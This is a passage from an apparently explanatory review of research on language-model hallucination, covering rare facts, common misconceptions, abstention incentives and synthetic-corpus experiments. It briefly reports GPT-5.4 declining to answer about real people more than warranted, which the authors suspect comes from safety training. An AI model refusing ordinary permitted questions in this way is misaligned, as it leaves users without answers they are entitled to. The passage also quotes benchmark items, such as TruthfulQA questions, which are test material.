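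The prompt may have caused some of the rise in recall. It told models that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one only 5 or 10. In a separate experiment, raising these numbers increased GPT-5.4's recall from 20.7% to 27.4%. A model that knew the same share of facts about obscure and famous subjects could therefore show higher recall for the famous ones just by following the instructions. Even the obscure subjects had Wikipedia articles of at least 2,000 characters and at least 10 statements in Wikidata, so the experiment can't show what happens with facts that appear only once or twice in the training data.

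Giordano and Razniewski also tested models on 100 made-up subjects, including a "Valdora Strait" and a "National Archive of Future Events", for which the right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 made 213 statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made 617 about 91. GPT-5.4 abstained far more than the others, and sometimes too much. In another experiment, it returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to discuss individuals, so its low recall on people is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

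### Estimating what the training data lacks

The theory behind claim (a) begins with an older statistical problem: estimating how likely the next item is to be one that hasn't appeared in the sample so far. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of items that appear exactly once divided by the sample size.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sentences, each sentence gives one person's birthday. 200 are about people who appear only once, and the other 800 are about 80 people who appear ten times each. If someone removes a sentence at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that person's birthday. The next sentence added is in much the same position as the one removed, so there is also about a 20% chance that it gives the birthday of someone not yet mentioned.

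Singletons here make up 20% of the sentences but cover 200 of the 280 people, or 71%. The theorems below use the share of sentences. Dividing by the number of different facts instead would give a far higher minimum error rate than the theorems support.

Kalai and Vempala connected this estimate to language models. They argue roughly that if 20% of future sentences will give birthdays that aren't in the training data, about 20% of a calibrated model's output should also give such birthdays. But no rule connects a person to a date, so the model can't distinguish the true unseen birthdays from the false ones. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

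Their simplest version of the result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last term is small for large corpora, at 0.007 for a million documents. The term before it is tiny for statements like "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday", because there are far more false statements of that kind than true ones. But for birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting that from a singleton share of 0.2 gives a negative number, so this version guarantees nothing about birthdays.

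A newer theorem does cover them. It comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in the journal *Nature*. It also allows for prompts and for training examples that say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton share, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2 and m = 364, and a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0), 100 million examples give a minimum error rate of about 18%. A million examples give only about 8%, because the term with N in it is still large. The minimum approaches 20% as N grows, which is the basis for Kalai and colleagues' statement that if 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a pretrained model should get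 at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also proved that some calibrated method can keep its errors down to about the singleton share, so no general theorem of this kind could guarantee a much higher error rate.

### What the theorem assumes

The *Nature* theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer chosen at random and independently of the others, and that this answer can be written in only one way. It also assumes that people ask about each subject as often as the training text discusses it. A test that picks people evenly from a register of births would break this last assumption. It would include far more people who never appear in the training text, so its error rate should be well above 20%. A quiz about celebrities should produce far fewer errors.

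Where every fact appears many times, the minimum is zero. This fits capital cities, which models rarely get wrong, but a minimum of zero doesn't guarantee accuracy. The titles of books and articles tend to appear repeatedly, on their authors' websites and in other people's references, yet models have often invented titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many. The theorem also doesn't cover facts that a model can work out from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger.

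Giving up calibration doesn't necessarily prevent errors. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) studied the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Using Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, they proved that a model which produces new statements will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data can't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. A model that only repeated its training data would avoid this problem.

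Such a model would be safe only because these proofs assume that the training data is true. In Das and Srivastava's version, a fact is any statement that the source of the text can produce. If the source is a website full of myths, the myths count as facts, and a model that repeats them hasn't hallucinated. The theorems therefore support claim (a) but don't apply to claim (b), which is about common falsehoods.

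### Changing the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by creating training sets with different shares of singletons. They began with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. The training sets contained 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A model hallucinated if it combined these into a false record, for example by giving a film the wrong director. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate didn't reach 100% because miscalibration also rose, and Kalai and Vempala's formula subtracts miscalibration from the singleton share.

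They then used made-up biographies to train four language models that were small even for 2022. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models hallucinated less when it was low. This is good evidence that the mixture of common and rare facts affects the error rate, because the researchers controlled the mixture. However, each training set had 10,000 examples, so those with fewer singletons also contained fewer different biographies. Models trained on those sets had less to remember and more chances to learn it, and we can't tell from this experiment how much each of these contributed.

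Miao and Kearns also tried making a model less calibrated on purpose. In one run, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training, and the hallucination rate of the smallest model, T5-Small, fell by about 40%. But they measured this rate while the model was free to choose whom to write about. Repeating some biographies probably led it to write about those people more often, which would reduce false statements without teaching it anything about other people. When asked for particular facts, the model was about as accurate as before the repetition, whereas with ordinary training its accuracy kept improving. The repetition would therefore help little or not at all with questions about rare people.

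The method also failed in two versions of GPT-2, where repeating examples late in training increased hallucination. Repeating them early reduced it by 8 to 10%, and doing both had almost no effect in any of the four models. Miao and Kearns recommend choosing the timing to suit the type of model, but two models of each type are not much evidence for a general rule. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, which tests their own theorem, so an independent test on larger models would be valuable.

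### Why an assistant can escape the bound

Kalai and Vempala caution that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. An assistant that memorized every birthday in its training data and answered "I don't know" about everyone else would never make an error, even if 20% of the questions were about people who don't appear in that data.

This is consistent with the theorem because the assistant is badly calibrated. Its δ is the difference between the share of its own replies to which it gives a probability above 1/364 and the share of replies in real text to which it does. The assistant gives a probability of 1 to everything it says, including "I don't know", so all its own replies exceed the threshold. But if real text always gives a date, the real replies exceed it only in the 80% of cases where the assistant knows the date. δ is therefore 0.2, which cancels the singleton share of 0.2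 and leaves a minimum error rate of zero.

Post-training can therefore remove these errors by teaching a model to abstain. How much developers push for this depends partly on how they score their models. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only when

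p > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used evaluations and found that only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

As a remedy, they propose telling the model how the test will be scored. They reran the SimpleQA questions on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

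| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower score in the first run, without the instruction, came from abstaining. Deducting 1 point for each wrong answer in that run would have given GPT-5-mini a score of −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2, both below the 0 a model would get by never answering. GPT-5-mini therefore guessed too often for a penalty of that size, though nobody had told it about one.

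Ordinary scoring, which considers only accuracy, can also lead developers to reject a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues had several leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For GPT-5, this reduced accuracy from 49% to 42%, but correct answers minus wrong answers rose from 5 to 28 per 100 questions.

Researchers can separate abstention from poor recall of rare facts by running a test twice. In one run, they tell the model to always guess, which measures how much it can recall at each level of exposure. In the other, they tell it that wrong answers will be penalized, which tests whether it can recognize when its recall is unreliable.

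### How to read a hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main result is a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The remaining 9% or so were abstentions or partial answers.

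The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis calculates by dividing the wrong answers by all the responses that weren't correct, including abstentions and partial answers. For Fable 5.2, that is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Because the published accuracy and net score are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. About 13% of the answers the model gives are false, but a reader could easily mistake the hallucination rate for that percentage.

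The hallucination rate is useful for showing how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the correct answer, but it can get worse when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5 of every 9 questions on which it now abstains or answers only partly, its accuracy would rise to 84% and it would still get 12% of questions wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%, because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by a smaller number of questions not answered correctly.

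A model can also get a low rate by answering few questions correctly and abstaining on most of the rest. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4% each, but the next lowest is LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model with an 8% rate that answered only a tenth of the questions correctly would get about 7% of all questions wrong. It would make fewer errors than Fable 5.2, but it would answer only one question in ten correctly, compared with about eight in ten for Fable 5.2.

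Artificial Analysis reports its results by field, not by how often each fact appears in training data, so they don't show whether the questions that Fable 5.2 fails are mostly about rare facts. Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, but a researcher with access to the questions could count the relevant documents in an open corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did for GPT-3. Comparing wrong answers and abstentions across those counts would then show whether the best models still make more errors when facts are rare or mostly abstain.

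## Testing whether a common wrong answer beats a rarer correct one

Errors on rare facts may just be guesses, so to test claim (b), that a common falsehood beats a rarer truth, researchers need questions whose common answer is wrong.

### Building a question and its control

"What is the capital of Australia?" is a good test question because people often answer Sydney. A model that gives the same answer may be repeating a common mistake, or it may have misread the question or know very little about Australia. A closely matched control question whose common answer is right, such as "What is the largest city in Australia?", helps separate these explanations. A model that answers "Sydney" to both is behaving as claim (b) predicts, while one that gets both wrong probably has some other problem.

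A single pair of questions proves little, so a test needs many. If a model got 20% of the main questions and 20% of the controls wrong, there would be no sign that popular wrong answers were causing errors. If it got 20% of the main questions but only 2% of the controls wrong, the result would be consistent with claim (b). But the gap could also arise because the correct answers to the control questions are common, and models are more accurate on commonly stated facts anyway.

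Ruling that out requires a second control question, whose correct answer is as rare as the first question's but has no common wrong answer competing with it. For Canberra, the control could ask for the capital of a country whose capital is also its largest city, provided that the names of the capital and country appear together about as often as "Canberra" and "Australia" do. Most published tests use only the first kind of control or none, so claim (a) could explain part of what they find.

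### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

The best-known test of common falsehoods is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). The researchers wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The researchers judged the answers themselves and counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as true. They also recorded whether each answer was informative.

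The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. The human figure of 94% comes from one participant, who answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. It shows that a careful person can answer the questions, but it doesn't measure how many of these misconceptions the public believes.

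The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, is the share of informative answers that were true.

| Model | True | True and informative | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 10.3% | 19% |
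| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, encouraged to be truthful | 58.1% | 21.4% | 34% |

The last column hardly changes with model size. The small models often scored points for true but irrelevant answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models made more false statements, mostly because more of their answers addressed the question. The 58% should be read with the same caution, since nearly two-thirds of those true answers were uninformative.

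Model size did have some effect of its own. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to a fixed set of true and false answers, so a model couldn't score better by giving an irrelevant answer. The larger GPT-J still did 12% worse than the smallest GPT-Neo, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

The way the researchers chose their questions also affects the scores. They tested questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about the model to write another 380, which they did not test. Questions chosen this way can show that certain errors exist, but not how often people would encounter them in ordinary use. The selection also puts the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average truth score was 0.28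 on the untested questions, and its overall score of 0.21 implies only about 0.14 on the 437 filtered ones.

How the researchers chose the questions doesn't explain the whole effect of model size, though. On the untried questions, the largest GPT-3 still scored below the smallest (0.28 against 0.38). GPT-J also scored below the smallest GPT-Neo (0.29 against 0.38), and the researchers hadn't used either model to choose questions.

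As a control, Lin and colleagues turned questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions probably didn't make the originals hard for them. Rewording the originals made little difference. Both results support the view that many of the false answers imitate things people write.

The link between size and falsehood soon weakened in newer models. On the multiple-choice version, scores rose with size among the largest versions of DeepMind's Gopher, OpenAI's InstructGPT and a model from Anthropic. Anthropic's model showed the old decline without a training step meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. This suggests that the decline depended on how developers trained a model, not on size alone. The improvement was slow. Extending InstructGPT's trend, which rested on three data points, gave a score of only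 48% at 10^20 parameters, against 95% for the human participant.

Those models are several generations old, so their scores can't show how today's assistants would do or whether their size still matters. A high score today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have trained on them.

### Names that often appear together

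Lin and colleagues assumed that their false answers were common in training text but didn't count them. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, did count, but they counted names instead of whole statements. They tested GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models on facts from 41 relations, such as place of birth and owner. They then searched the Pile, the 800-gigabyte collection that these models were trained on, for documents that contained both the subject and a possible answer.

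GPT-J gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. "Bell Labs" appeared with "Google" in 5,167 documents and with "Nokia" in 1,744. The model also gave Yutaka Abe's place of death as Tokyo (43 documents) instead of Kyoto (14). In 38% of its errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct one did. A preference for whatever appears most often with the subject can't explain the other 62%, in which the correct answer appeared with it at least as often as the wrong one.

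Kang and Choi also grouped the model's errors by the share of documents mentioning the subject that also mention the correct answer. When that share was close to 100%, none of the model's wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. When it was close to zero, 95% of them did. They conclude that the bias is worse for rare facts, but their calculation would produce much of this pattern anyway. A wrong answer can hardly be more frequent than a correct one that appears in nearly all of the subject's documents, while almost any word is more frequent than one that appears in hardly any. To find out how much of the pattern is left to explain, they would need to know how often a randomly chosen wrong answer of the right type appears with the subject more often than the correct one.

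Some evidence suggests that the errors were not random. For the rarest facts, the model's wrong answers appeared in an average of 26% of the subject's documents, compared with 1% for the correct answers. Part of that difference may arise because places like London appear in many documents, whatever their subject.

Following co-occurrence is often a good strategy. When the researchers limited the options to answers of the right type, always choosing the one that appears most often with the subject was correct about 60% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-J was. To reduce the model's reliance on co-occurrence, they also trained it further on a set of facts after removing up to half of them, starting with those whose subject and answer appear together most often. This helped the model memorize rare facts in the set but made little difference to facts outside it.

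As with Sydney and Australia, these counts are better evidence of misleading associations than of repeated falsehoods, because they don't show that anyone wrote the false statement.

### Errors about popular subjects

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for associations inside the model instead of in its training text. They put 12,293 factual questions to each of two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, then measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association with the subject. An example would be "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", since Obama has strong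 ties to Chicago but was born in Honolulu. If the change was smaller, the model was making little use of the name, as when it guesses about someone it knows nothing about.

The researchers grouped the subjects by Wikipedia page views. For Llama's least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were association-driven errors and 94% were other errors. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Total errors fell from 95% to 48% of answers, as claim (a) predicts, but the association-driven share of those errors rose from about 1% to 29%. The finding that models make more mistakes about rare facts still holds, but a larger share of their mistakes about well-known subjects comes from misapplying learned associations.

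The exact percentages depend on the threshold the researchers chose. They used an average, so some correct answers must fall below it and count as "unassociated", and a lower threshold would have classified more errors as association-driven. An answer can also depend on a name without the two being frequently associated. A model might say that a person it has never read about was born in Tokyo just because the person's name is Japanese.

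The distinction matters for teaching models to abstain. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type. After similar training on association-driven errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type. Its internal activity during association-driven errors looked much like its activity when it recalled a fact correctly, so the training had little basis for separating the two. This training may therefore remove many guesses about obscure people but leave confident mistakes about famous ones.

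### Opinions credited to Justice Story

Language models can overuse familiar names when answering legal questions. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models who had written the majority opinion in cases from a sample of 5,000 US Supreme Court decisions, spread evenly over the years. They compared how often each model named a justice with how many of the opinions that justice had written. All the models named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, an influential justice who wrote the opinion in the *Amistad* case. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), which summarises an earlier draft of the paper, attributes the overuse of Story's name to GPT-3.5, but the revised paper attributes it to Llama 2.

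The cases that Story did write serve as a control. A model that names him too readily will score well on those cases and poorly on his colleagues', so a test should report accuracy for the two groups separately.

Fame is a plausible explanation for Story but a less convincing one for John McLean, whom Google's PaLM 2 favoured. McLean is better known for his dissents, notably in *Dred Scott*, than for majority opinions. His name may appear beside famous cases because he disagreed with them, which would make this another error of association, but Dahl and colleagues didn't count names in training text. The study's other results on prominence are also mixed. Three of the models had much lower error rates on roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, measured by citations. But among the federal appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider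 the most influential.

### When the evidence is in the prompt

A familiar statement can also mislead a model that has been given the evidence it needs. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could judge if one sentence follows from another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the conclusion "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers then replaced each first sentence with a random one about the same names, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion was just as familiar but no longer followed.

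They also asked each model whether the conclusion on its own was true, false or unknown, and treated "true" as a sign that the training text had stated it. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to say wrongly that a conclusion followed when it had called that conclusion true. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so post-training can't be the sole source of the effect.

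A second experiment tested whether the models favored conclusions with more common wording. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and inferences often go from specific to general, as from "sprint" to "run". A model could therefore do fairly well by accepting any conclusion worded more commonly than its premise. The researchers replaced names with labels like "location X" so that the models couldn't recall the statements, and estimated word frequency from Google's counts of words in books. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a conclusion when its wording was more common than the premise's.

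McKenna and colleagues then compared inferences where each shortcut gives the right answer with inferences where it gives the wrong one. A score of 0 means chance performance, and 100 means perfect performance.

| Model | Familiar conclusion: shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Common wording: shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
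| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

Familiarity lowered scores much more than wording did, but the size of the effect depended on the material. On a second set of inferences, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4 when familiarity favored the wrong answer.

Several features of the design could inflate the results. The main inferences take the form "Given this, is it true that…?", and a reader could reasonably say yes simply because the conclusion is true. The researchers reduced this ambiguity by offering "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" as answers and including four worked examples. Telling the models to ignore what they knew made little difference. A hand check found that 9.6% of the random premises supported their conclusions, so a few of the answers counted as errors were correct. Also, a model labeling a statement as true is only indirect evidence that its training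 text contained the statement.

These errors suggest that an assistant answering from a company's rulebook might give the usual rule from elsewhere instead of the company's own. In many of them, though, the familiar statement was true, so those errors don't show a model repeating a popular falsehood.

### Choosing between two scientists

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a July 2026 test of whether newer models make such errors even when they know the relevant facts. Each of the 2,925 questions names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, apart from one decisive fact. In the paper's example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description is of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity may draw a model towards Einstein.

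When the prompt gave only the two scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the researchers added profiles of both scientists, no model got more than 3.4% wrong. The researchers had used Gemini to help write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the others.

The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think briefly, answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain these errors. Longer thinking reduced Claude's overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but barely helped GPT-5.2 and slightly hurt Gemini.

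Fame doesn't explain the errors either. The researchers scored each scientist's fame from the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia article. All the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, whereas a bias toward better-known names would have produced more. Claude's error rate at the brief setting was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the rest.

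The paper suggests that narrower associations are responsible, such as the link between a scientist and a particular award. It supports this with a theorem in which the odds of a wrong answer are at least about equal to the misleading association's frequency in the training text divided by the correct one's. If the misleading association were three times as common, the model would be wrong at least about 75% of the time. But the theorem assumes that nothing else in the prompt changes the odds between the two candidates, so it excludes any use of the decisive fact. The models answered most questions correctly, so either the misleading association was seldom the more common one or the models did use that fact. The researchers didn't measure the frequencies, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

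### What sounds true

Some false statements sound right whether or not people often make them. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models follow truth or plausibility when the two conflict. They first showed a model a list of obviously true and obviously false statements with correct labels, such as "Crocodiles are reptiles" (true) and "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). Labeling these statements by whether they are true or by whether they sound true would give the same answers. The model then had to label statements for which the two rules give different answers.

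The test used 287 surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", and 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". A model that labeled every statement false would get all the misconceptions right and all the surprising truths wrong, so doing well on both sets requires telling them apart.

The researchers ran the test on versions of OLMo 3 saved at many points during pretraining. The model switched back and forth between the two rules rather than improving steadily, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Similar switches were abrupt in a related arithmetic test. After several examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, the model could either do the next sum or continue the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

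This is a problem for any comparison based on one saved version of each model. If the scores of a small and a large model both swing like this, the apparent effect of size may depend on when the developer stopped training. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the larger OLMo generally resisted superficial patterns more often than the smaller one, but it still sometimes followed them. Testing several neighbouring versions and reporting the range would be fairer.

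A wrong label here may come from ambiguity in the task rather than from the misconception. The examples don't specify which rule to follow, so a model that can correctly classify frogs as amphibians may still label statements by plausibility. Asking "Are frogs reptiles?" without the examples would help to distinguish the two causes.

### Wording, ambiguity and uncounted text

Trick wording can produce wrong answers that have nothing to do with frequency. One TruthfulQA question is about a reasonable defence if you suspect that someone is a vampire in real life. GPT-3 suggested inviting the person in and staking them, which counted as false, although a person might give the same answer while playing along. The July 2026 study also includes 500 everyday choices, with error rates from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In one of them, a tester is waiting to pull a trailer's breakaway switch,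 and the choice is whether to tow the trailer over or walk. Someone who has never handled a trailer might not realize that the switch is on it.

Researchers can find questions with disputable answers by giving the questions to people who don't know the purpose of the test. Lin and colleagues had one outsider choose between a true and a false answer for each of 100 questions, and this person disagreed with their answer key on 7%. That is too few to explain the low scores in 2021, but it would matter when comparing two models that both score above 90%.

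The most serious gap is that nobody has counted how often each falsehood and each truth is asserted in the training text. Some of TruthfulQA's false answers may be rarer than their corrections, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which is on Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions. Other false answers may not reflect a misconception. For example, when GPT-J was asked whether it was an artificial intelligence, its answer was no. Almost everyone who has written that answer was a person telling the truth.

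An open model would allow a better test. Researchers could label passages from its training text as asserting or denying each misconception, then group the questions by the share of passages that assert it. If claim (b) is right, errors should become more common as that share rises, even among questions with the same number of passages stating the truth. Differences in style between the two kinds of passage could still affect the result.

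## Training models on contradictory text to separate frequency from truth

Researchers who write the training text themselves know exactly how often it asserts or denies each claim, which is very hard to count in natural text. If the corpus answers each question once correctly and once wrongly, in the same style, a model that matches frequencies gives the correct answer a share of 0.5. That share is the baseline for the test, and counts alone can't explain a result reliably above it.

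### Two solutions to every problem

Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematics problems of four kinds (multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation) and wrote two worked solutions for each, one right and one wrong. For example, the right solution to 3(2x + 5) − 4x ends in 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, a step in each wrong solution goes wrong unpredictably, so the solution might end in 2x + 11. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to one type of problem follow a single false rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong answer here is 2x + 5, which a model can predict if it learns the rule.

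Krestnikov trained models of four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, on each version, with four runs per size. Further runs used models of up to 3.08 billion parameters and related corpora in which each solution had an even chance of being right.

### Why pairwise comparisons favour the truth

Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the right and wrong solutions overstates its preference for truth when errors can take several forms. Suppose a problem has four possible wrong answers and the model can't predict which one the corpus contains. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are right will give 0.5 to the right answer and 0.125 to each wrong one. The right answer then gets the higher probability in every pairwise comparison, although the model has no preference for truth. Measuring the right answer's share of the probability within each pair doesn't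 remove the bias, because that share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. Krestnikov calls this effect mass splitting, because the wrong answers split the remaining probability among them.

The solution is to add up all the wrong answers:

correct share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong 1) + … + P(wrong n)]

With four wrong answers, this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, and the baseline stays at 0.5 for any number of wrong answers. The calculation requires a complete list of the possible errors, which Krestnikov had because the program that generated them could produce only a limited number for each problem, 12 on average.

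The table shows how much the results depend on the measure when errors are scattered. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems for which the model assigned a higher per-token likelihood to the right solution than to the wrong one in the corpus.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Correct share against the one error in the corpus | Correct share against all possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% |
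| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct share was 9 points above the baseline, but the advantage appeared to be 28 or 37 points on the other two measures. With 12 equally likely errors, a model with no preference could score 92% on the measure that gave 77.6%, so the 77.6% is not evidence of a preference for truth.

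The low shares in the smaller models don't show a preference for errors, because a model that hasn't learned the mathematics gives some probability to answers that never appeared in its training text, and all of these count against the right one. Krestnikov checked this with models trained only on correct solutions to a related set of problems, for which the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. A small preference for truth could therefore go undetected in the smallest models. Models trained on a second corpus, which did not pair the solutions, had a correct share of 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million. The largest models showed a preference for truth with both corpora, but the preference appeared at a smaller size with the second.

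### A consistent false rule loses no ground

When the errors followed one false rule, the correct share at 86 million parameters was 48.8%. Mass splitting can't affect this figure because each problem has only one wrong answer. The share is slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3%. The models therefore showed no preference for the true rule.

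The contrast also held in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Their correct share ranged from 54.5% to 56.8% with scattered errors and from 49.3% to 50.7% with a consistent rule. The preference for truth didn't grow with size over this range, but these models trained on less than half of their corpus, and longer training might have changed the result. Model design may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design reached only 51.2% with scattered errors, compared with 56.8% for a newer design of almost the same size.

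Krestnikov also altered 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one version, a fixed list of substitutions changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". After training on an even mixture of original and altered text, models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of new pairs, so they didn't reject the consistent falsehoods either. When the substitutions were random, models preferred the true paragraph in about 70% of pairs. This doesn't show a preference for truth, because random substitution can produce so many false versions of a paragraph that a model matching only frequency would score close to 100%.

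Another experiment suggests that the key factor is whether a model can predict the error. One digit of each problem determined which of ten errors the corpus used for the wrong answer, a pattern that a model can learn. In models with 418 million or more parameters, the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 55% to 57% when the errors were random. Yet in the 474-million-parameter model, the right answer had 65% of the probability shared between it and the corpus's wrong answer. The lower correct share may therefore reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic rather than a preference for the falsehood. Krestnikov had deleted the models after testing, so could not check this.

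A consistent error does not always compete equally with the truth. One false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, and it did worse than the correct rule. The correct share was 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

### When the wrong answer is in the majority

Krestnikov next made the consistent false rule more common than the true one. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs when 70% of solutions followed the false rule, and to 90% when 80% did.

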